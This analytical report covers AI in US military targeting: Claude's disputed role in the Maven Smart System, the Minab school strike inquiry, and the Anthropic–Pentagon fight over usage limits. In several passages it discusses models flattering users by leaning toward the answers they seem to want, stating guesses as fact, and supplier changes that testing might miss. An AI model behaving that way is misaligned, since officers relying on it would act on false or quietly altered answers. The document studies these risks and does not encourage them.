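Journalists have given two main accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did in MSS. In the first, it helped to propose targets. Reece (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report on MSS's ranked target lists, which said that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" during planning for a possible strike on Iran. The newspaper attributed this to two unnamed people. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays more of that report, adds that most parts of the military were using Claude with Maven every day.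 Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, recounts that *The Wall Street Journal* listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" among Claude's uses.

In the second account, Claude was mostly an interface. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules and models work together and does not directly recommend targets. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says Claude scans and summarises documents, while MSS itself can suggest possible targets.

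The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The *Post*'s sentence attributes the target suggestions to Maven, so other software may have made the list and Claude may have explained or sorted it. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* likewise attributes the suggestions to "the system". Defense One argues that Claude was not a necessary component, since MSS could fuse data and assess damage before it had any language model. That is a good reason to think MSS could run without Claude, but it is not evidence of what Claude did once Palantir had added it.

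A summariser can influence a target list without recommending strikes, because officers will probably concentrate on the sites it mentions. There is fairly good evidence that Claude took part in the work that produced target lists, but only weak evidence that it came up with targets by itself. Even the *Post*'s figure of "hundreds" of targets is lower than the 1,000 or more that US forces struck on the first day.

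Officials and executives have added little to what is known. Iran's UN envoy alleged in November 2026 that systems from Palantir and Anthropic had selected some 2,000 targets during four days of fighting, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). The envoy represents one side in the war, and "selected" could mean anything from putting a site on a list to approving the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. But he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab school strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), so he could not say how much the person making that decision had relied on it.

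Besides Claude, US forces also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to US government statements reported in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

### Did targeting become five times faster?

An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book claims that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, and CSIS repeats the claim. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports that MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

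Neither version defines what it means to "process" a target, which could mean writing up a nomination, checking the intelligence or choosing a weapon. Speed and daily output are also different measurements, because a headquarters can raise its output by working on more targets at once without processing each one faster. Manson's figure of 5,000 a day matches what officials told GAO they believed advanced AI could reach at the 18th Airborne Corps, so it was originally a forecast if it has the same origin.

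The totals from actual wars are far lower. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps gave Ukraine 70 targets on some days in 2022 and 267 on its busiest day. The 13,000 targets in 38 days that Stanley cited for the Iran war average 342 a day, about 7% of 5,000. The total for the first day of that war was about what MSS could supposedly handle without language models.

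These counts don't disprove the claim, because they leave out targets that staff examined and dismissed. But the pace of the strikes is not evidence for the claim either. Manson told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

A fivefold gain would also be hard to achieve without changing the review. Suppose preparing a target takes 50 minutes and reviewing it takes ten. If a model makes the preparation five times faster, the whole job takes 20 minutes, a threefold gain. A fivefold gain would mean finishing in 12 minutes, so staff would have to either prepare each target in two minutes or shorten the review.

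Kraus praises the book's neutrality but says military leaders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. Language models have very probably sped up some of the reading and writing, but a fivefold speedup for targeting as a whole is unproven. That figure has no published method, and an unnamed official from the agency that builds Maven's models is a weak source for it.

### How an answer goes wrong

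CSIS, Defense One and Albergotti describe what the language models in MSS do, but none gives an error rate. Describing the models' reliability would take several rates, because answers can be wrong in different ways and readers can catch only some of these errors by opening the references.

| Error | In the depot example | Do the references reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses a report | The model never receives the drone team's report | No |
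| The model omits a report | It receives the report but leaves it out of the summary | Only if the interface lists everything the search retrieved |
| The model blends a conflict | It writes "near the depot" when reports give two different places | Yes, if the officer opens both |
| The citation is wrong | It cites a report of "long vehicles" for "missile launchers" | Yes |
| The question is leading | "Confirm that the battery is at the depot" favours reports that say so | No |
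| The model guesses | It gives a battery's usual number of launchers as the number present | Often, because no report contains the number |

A leading question can distort an answer in two ways. Its wording shapes the search, and the model may then lean towards the answer the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows that models are prone to sycophancy, bias, escalation and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but does not yet have sufficient fixes for any of them. A quick check is to ask the opposite question, "Has the battery left the depot?", and see whether different reports come back.

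Guessing matters most when the reports don't contain the answer. If the officer asks how many launchers are at the depot and no report has a number, a model that tends to guess may make one up.

Two models could each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in how they handle the other 40. Suppose one gave wrong answers to 20 and declined to answer the rest, while the other gave only four wrong answers and declined to answer 36. An officer would probably find the second model more irritating but should usually prefer it. If a supplier replaced one model with the other and left the interface unchanged, users would see no sign that the number of wrong answers had changed.

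### Compared with a human briefer

Human briefers also leave things out. Someone with five minutes to brief a general on forty reports will drop most of what they contain, and may have read only half of them. Targeting errors also happened without language models. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that, despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a US airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

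But a general can ask a briefer what the briefing left out, and the briefer may remember the villager's account or admit to having skipped half the pile. A model can answer too, but unless it searches again, it can draw only on the ten reports it received. People in the headquarters also know which briefers have been wrong before, whereas a model's answers read just as smoothly on subjects it handles badly.

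A model's advantage is how much it can read. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to repeat the analysts' error at Minab because it can take in far more information. That seems right about capacity, but a model that receives only ten search results isn't using that capacity. Someone has to set the system up to read all forty reports and connect it to the public sources that may contain the missing fact.

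If the material is too long for one pass, software can summarise it in batches and then summarise the summaries, but each stage can lose details. If each stage has a 90% chance of keeping the villager's account, the chance that it is still there after three stages is 73%.

It also takes more computing power, and secure computing is scarce. Harper reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, called this one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Mazol wants Congress to fund government-owned data centres and containers of computers that can travel with the forces.

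Much of the useful data is also out of reach. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two possible uses of AI, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air sorties. The main obstacle in both was getting access to data, which was harder than writing the software. Units keep much of the information in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets they designed themselves. Language models handle untidy documents like these well, so they could save people a lot of reformatting, but only after someone gives the models access.

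Language models are probably most useful where a person can check the result quickly. For example, an officer who believes a battery is at a depot can ask a model to search forty reports for any that suggest otherwise. If it returns six and four are irrelevant, the officer can still read all six in a few minutes. If it returns none, the officer has no reports to check and should find out how many of the forty the model processed.

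## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at a building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and recorded them in a tool that the people who develop targets did not use. The official target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had become a primary school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the school, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

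### A school beside a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site. Images from 2016 show a fence between the base and the school, and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. It adds that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

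Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The missiles hit around 10:45, the provincial governor said in an account published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while some children were still waiting to go home.

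Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes three strikes on the compound, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly taken the pupils for safety. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. The damage suggests that planners had targeted the buildings individually and that the missiles hit where they were aimed.

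Published counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest count, which includes 120 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months identifying victims and has named 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175.

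The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Associated Press says state media gave 168 as the total, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The Airwars range is the best supported because it is based on named individuals. Iran had still not released a full list of names when the Associated Press published its account in July.

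### What have the inquiries found?

Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had hit the school. President Donald Trump nevertheless publicly blamed Iran. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had contradicted the president, and an official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error". The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version of the report in April.

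CENTCOM kept the report. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM staff also let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although US forces were still striking Iran. Planners choosing targets that spring may therefore not have known exactly how the mistake at Minab happened.

By early July, no one had ordered the third stage of the battle damage assessment either, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, because the agencies that might be at fault should not examine themselves. This is a reasonable argument for an outside investigator, but it does not explain why the findings have stayed secret.

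On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the Minab strike, O'Connor reports. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it had accepted responsibility and given details in less than a month. On 30 November, *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, described the first civil court hearing for the victims' families in Tehran.

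In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to do so and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission presumably worked without the Pentagon's report.

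Almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous US officials, some of whom may belong to organisations that share the blame.

### A note in the wrong tool

The DIA oversees the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. It had listed the Minab compound as a military site for years. CENTCOM officers used DIA data to create the strike coordinates, and Just Security says they reportedly did not check whether the data was current.

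The entry may have gone uncorrected partly because Iran's navy was a low priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. If those reviewers relied on MIDB, repeated reviews would have added little, because each reviewer would have been checking the entry against itself.

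GAO had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. MARS, the automated system that is years late in replacing MIDB, would have helped at Minab only if it had taken in the 2019 note or compared the old record with newer images. Moving the old entry into MARS unchanged would have left the school labelled as a naval facility.

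Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* reported that the images planners used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was already there by 2016 and the playground markings by 2018, so if the seven-year figure is right, the images could already have shown a school.

Albergotti, whose sources include former military officials, argues that reviewers had little reason for doubt unless they compared current images with older ones. This is convincing for a new wall, since bases often build walls, but less so for playground markings. Still, a reviewer who expected to see a naval base might have mistaken a painted yard for a parade ground.

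### Warnings that commanders passed over

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases about the age of the intelligence on targets in Iran. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Accounts of the warnings differ slightly. The New Arab says repeated alerts to verify old intelligence appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". *CNN узнал, почему США уничтожили школу для девочек в Иране* (Колиниченко, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, says the warnings were in MIDB and MARS.

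None of these accounts makes clear whether the school's own record carried a warning. Commanders who saw only a general notice that much of the Iran data was old would have known that some targets were probably wrong, but not which ones. A warning on the school's record would have shown them that this target needed checking, though officers may have grown used to clicking past such warnings if hundreds of records carried them.

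The analysts could not update everything before the war began. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, and the intelligence on each one could be extensive and several years old. Commanders could still have struck the recently checked sites first and left the others until someone had reviewed them. Waiting might have let boats and crews leave a base, but the buildings could have been struck later, since the war went on for months.

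It is also unclear whether CENTCOM requested target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target and is optional under US doctrine. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but that review may have covered only whether the strikes would be legal and serve the commander's aims. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

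According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike and send anything odd to computer-vision software, which compares images from different dates. This review was another chance to catch the error, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place for Minab. If reviewers examined the school and approved it, their methods need to change, but better methods would not have helped if commanders skipped the review.

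Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

### Fewer people to check

By 2026 the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

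Hegseth had also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon created in late 2022 at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who began working there in 2024, told the Associated Press (AP) that the cuts had ended the office's work on updating no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official told the AP that the strike was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

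The cuts removed a safeguard that was already weak. Bryant also said that everyone knew the no-strike list was out of date while he was there, so the office had not solved the problem even when fully staffed. But spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which ten people could easily have shared during the months of planning. One person would need more than 12 working weeks. Nobody can know whether a full team would have flagged Minab, though an internet search for the site might have been enough.

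### What part did Maven play?

In a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described three failures: poor intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System (MSS). Staff entered the Minab site, still recorded as a Guard facility, into MSS along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

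Some users at CENTCOM had expected MSS to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, according to these officials. It is unclear why, but the design of such software may encourage the assumption. When one screen combines well over a hundred data sources, a user could easily suppose that the software has compared them and found no conflict.

But software can only compare the data it receives. The analyst's note was in a tool that wasn't connected to MSS, and nobody has reported that it reached MSS another way. A record's age is much easier to check, because the software needs only the date when someone last verified the record. Palantir's basic template for a target omits that date, and CENTCOM has not said whether its own version included it.

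Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. This is a good answer to a claim that the software malfunctioned, but the officials' complaint was about what users believed the software was doing. MSS may have worked as designed and still given its users false confidence. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, so at least some of what those users expected was technically possible.

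According to Калинин (2026), in *Удар США по школе в Иране*, a Pentagon official involved in the review blamed the military's confidence in its intelligence more broadly and said Minab showed the danger of being too sure. An officer that confident might not have checked the record in any software, old or new.

There is less evidence that Claude played a part. In March, The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error. No account of the investigation traces the choice of the school to Claude.

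Albergotti concluded in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. He noted that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably on a list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation and spoke six months later, so their account of how MSS was involved deserves more weight. But the two accounts largely describe different stages. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and others may later have relied on MSS to detect the error.

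### Which explanation fits best?

The reporting supports three explanations, and the Pentagon's own records could test each of them.

| Explanation | Main evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Human error in a database | The record was wrong for years and the 2019 note never reached it | The record's editing history and the notes of everyone who reviewed it |
| Too little time to verify | US forces struck over 1,000 targets in a day, after late additions to the lists and cuts to staff | The date the school joined the strike list and the time reviewers spent on it |
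| Misplaced trust in the software | Officials say some users expected MSS to flag old or conflicting records | What MSS displayed for the school, what users clicked on and what their training had told them |

The database error is the best-established explanation. The others depend on it, because neither haste nor trust in MSS would have led to this strike if the record had been correct. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. But every large database contains errors, so a full explanation must also cover why nobody caught this one.

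Lack of time explains some of that, but not why several reviewers missed the change in the years before the war, when nobody was preparing to strike a thousand targets in a day. General Caine also said that planners had months or even years to prepare. Haste would be a stronger explanation if planners added the school to the list in the last few weeks than if it had been there since before 2013.

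CNN's account involves a decision as well as a shortage of time. A commander who sees a warning and goes ahead has accepted a risk, which is different from an analyst running out of time. The difference matters for the UN mission's finding of recklessness, which depends on what people knew.

Misplaced trust in MSS is the explanation with the weakest public evidence, since it rests on unnamed officials describing what other unnamed people expected. It is also hard to reconcile with the dismissed warnings, because an officer who overrode a warning about old data was not relying on MSS to detect the problem. Both explanations could be true if they concern different people. Senior commanders may have dismissed the warnings while staff below them never saw any and assumed the record was sound because MSS had not flagged it. Usage logs could show whether this happened.

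Similar mistakes happened before the military had such software. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can make that kind of error happen faster.

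The most useful evidence would come from the other targets struck that day. Investigators could check how many of the target records as old as the school's were wrong. If the school's was the only one, the strike was a rare failure in a process that mostly worked despite the warnings. If dozens were wrong, US forces probably hit other misidentified buildings that attracted less attention because fewer people were inside.

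## Who can cut off or change the data a force depends on?

The outdated record behind the Minab strike belonged to the US military, whose officers could have corrected it. Many forces also rely on data and software that belong to someone else. A foreign government may supply the satellite images, one company the internet connection and another the mapping software. Any of these suppliers can cut off, delay or alter what it provides, and the officer using the map will notice some of these problems much sooner than others.

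### Seven layers of control

The table separates the layers at which an outsider can hold control and gives the likely effect on a commander's screen.

| Layer | If someone withdraws it | If someone delays or alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, such as a company's satellites | No new images arrive, but old symbols stay on the map | Vehicles appear where they were days ago |
| Communications | Live video and messages stop at once | Reports arrive late or in the wrong order |
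| Hosting (the servers that store the data) | Users cannot open the map or its records | The map loads slowly, and a changed record looks like any other |
| Fusion software | Staff return to separate systems and retyping | Tracks merge or split differently |
| AI models | Questions get no answer, or new images have no boxes | Answers and labels change, often with no visible sign |
| Updates | Nothing at first, then more and more missed objects | A new version makes different mistakes |
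| Rules on what an ally may see | The ally's new reports stop | The map looks complete but omits what the ally held back |

A lost connection is the easiest to notice because video freezes within seconds. When an image supplier stops sending pictures, the symbols based on its last ones stay on the display, so the loss is harder to notice. If a supplier held back its images for 48 hours, the symbols for hostile land units that depended on them would all remain, even though they had passed the 24-hour limit in the Joint Chiefs' 2008 rules.

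### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on 5 March, a few days after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The United States agreed to lift the pause on 11 March, after talks with Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia.

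The pause also covered commercial images. The US government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency service that gives allies images from private satellite companies. Maxar, which supplies many of the images, confirmed the suspension and said the government had made the decision.

Delta could run without these feeds, and Ukrainian drones could still film the front. The loss mattered more at long range, where Ukraine relied on American help to find targets for its rockets. Accounts differed on whether warnings of Russian missile launches also stopped. During the pause, Russian troops retook much of the land that Ukraine still held in Russia's Kursk region, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause. But Russian drones had been attacking the supply road there for weeks, so the pause probably made a bad position worse and did not cause the retreat by itself.

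### Who decides where Starlink works?

Ukraine depends on Starlink, and SpaceX, the private company that operates it, sometimes decides where it works. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. He argued that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Coverage there was already off, so the refusal limited where the Ukrainians planning an attack could operate rather than cutting an existing connection.

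A supplier can also cut off a force's data by accident. On 24 July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's software cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was down along the entire front. Units could still use radios and data already stored on their devices, but command posts that watched the battle through streamed video could no longer see it.

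In February 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and SpaceX introduced a register of approved Starlink terminals, and SpaceX blocked the others in Ukraine. Russian units that had obtained terminals through unofficial channels lost connections they had come to rely on. Some Ukrainian units also lost connections because they had not yet registered terminals bought by volunteers. The register helps Ukraine as long as the ministry and SpaceX agree about who belongs on it, but it also makes particular users easier to disconnect.

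### Satellite images of the Iran war

In the Iran war, the limits on commercial images mainly affected people outside the US military. In March 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying its images of the region, first by days and then by two weeks. In April it told customers it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the request of the US government. The stated aim was to stop adversaries from using the images to attack American and allied forces.

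This is a reasonable aim, since a fresh picture of an air base shows where the aircraft are parked. CENTCOM has government satellites and presumably lost little. News organisations, aid groups and researchers lost a way to check what each side said it had hit. After a two-week delay, a picture has lost most of its value to someone planning a missile attack, but an investigator can still use it. An indefinite hold keeps it from both. Older images helped outsiders examine the Minab strike, but without new ones, later strikes would be much harder to examine.

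### Why the Pentagon removed Claude

The longest public dispute over control concerns an AI model. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude supplied the language-model functions in MSS. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as admitting that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor". He said connecting a model to classified systems took so much work that he could not easily activate another.

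In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

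Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the military should decide, within the law, how to use a weapon or a tool. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems.

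Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He worried that a commander would have little time for such a call during an attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond these usage limits.

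The distrust also grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Media reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

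On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day, while US forces were still using Claude.

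### Could Anthropic have switched it off?

Anthropic showed in the California case that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. For a model already in use, this evidence contradicts Michael's warning, in a memo of 2 March, that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic also cannot see what military users type. The usage limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them.

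On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside one of the two supply chain designations. That designation was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and noted signs that officials did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, for example, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close here".

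Less than a month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that motives do not matter under this law. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

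Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and being called a threat.

The rulings agree more on the technical question than their outcomes suggest. Anthropic could not have blanked an officer's screen during the Iran war. Its influence lay in the next version of its model, which the Pentagon would want because older models fall behind. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, so they would probably notice a large change but might miss a small one. If a new version mishandled one question in 200, a test of 100 randomly chosen questions would miss the problem 61% of the time.

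A milder version of the problem occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. Users can see a refusal, but if a model became slightly less thorough on some subject, its answers would still look normal.

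Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain until a court decides otherwise.

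### Which models run in MSS now?

MSS users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. On 10 September Michael told reporters that all the work in MSS had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified use had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early March the Pentagon had ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days, so the remaining 10% or so missed the deadline at the start of September. In October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

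Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a reason to call the change a success. He gave no figures for how often each model misses a report or invents a fact.

A new model also restores only part of what users had if the software around it is limited. One US official, describing the GenAI.mil portal, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. Users of the portal could not yet build agents or connect the models to their email. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that access to data and tools can matter more than the choice of model.

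### What Europe depends on

NATO, Poland and Britain are all Palantir customers and could lose control of its software in several ways. Someone might read their data without permission, stop the updates or end the licence. NATO runs MSS on its own servers, which mainly protects against unauthorised access to its data. This should also keep the map available for a while after a supplier leaves, but the software would gradually become outdated.

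Swiss army staff examined these risks in a 2024 internal assessment, which journalists obtained the following year. It warned that US authorities might gain access to Swiss data and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists, and it advised the army to consider alternatives. Palantir rejects the claim about access and says that customers control their own data. But an army that controls its data can still need the company's engineers when the software fails.

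A well-known objection in Germany concerns the police. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse large amounts of personal data automatically, which Hesse did with Palantir's software. The ruling concerned the privacy of people in the databases and would apply equally to a German product, so it has little bearing on whether an army should depend on an American one.

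In November 2026 the German and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent in Berlin for Germany to use Ukraine's Delta system and help develop it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The German army had tried Delta in October in drone exercises with Ukrainian instructors, Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026) reports. A separate agreement will set the practical, technical and legal terms.

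The letter excludes all of Ukraine's operational data, including combat data. Germany would therefore get the mapping software but none of the Russian positions on Ukraine's map, and would need its own drones, reports and satellite images to fill the map. The exclusion protects Ukrainian units, whose positions could leak through a foreign network. It may also limit what Germany gains, because much of Delta's value in the war comes from the number of people who report to it.

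Ukraine plans to share Delta's source code with partners and keep sending them updates, and partners could add their own features. *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026) reports the plan as described by Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the centre that develops Delta. Ukrainian companies are to get access first, by the end of 2026, followed by months of testing, including security testing. The first foreign country would receive the system in 2027, and Zahriichuk expects early foreign users to test it rather than rely on it in operations.

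Having the source code would protect Germany better than an ordinary licence, because Germany could keep Delta running and repair it even if Ukraine stopped helping. But Germany would need programmers who understand the code, and each change they made could make Ukraine's next update harder to install.

### What would reduce the dependence?

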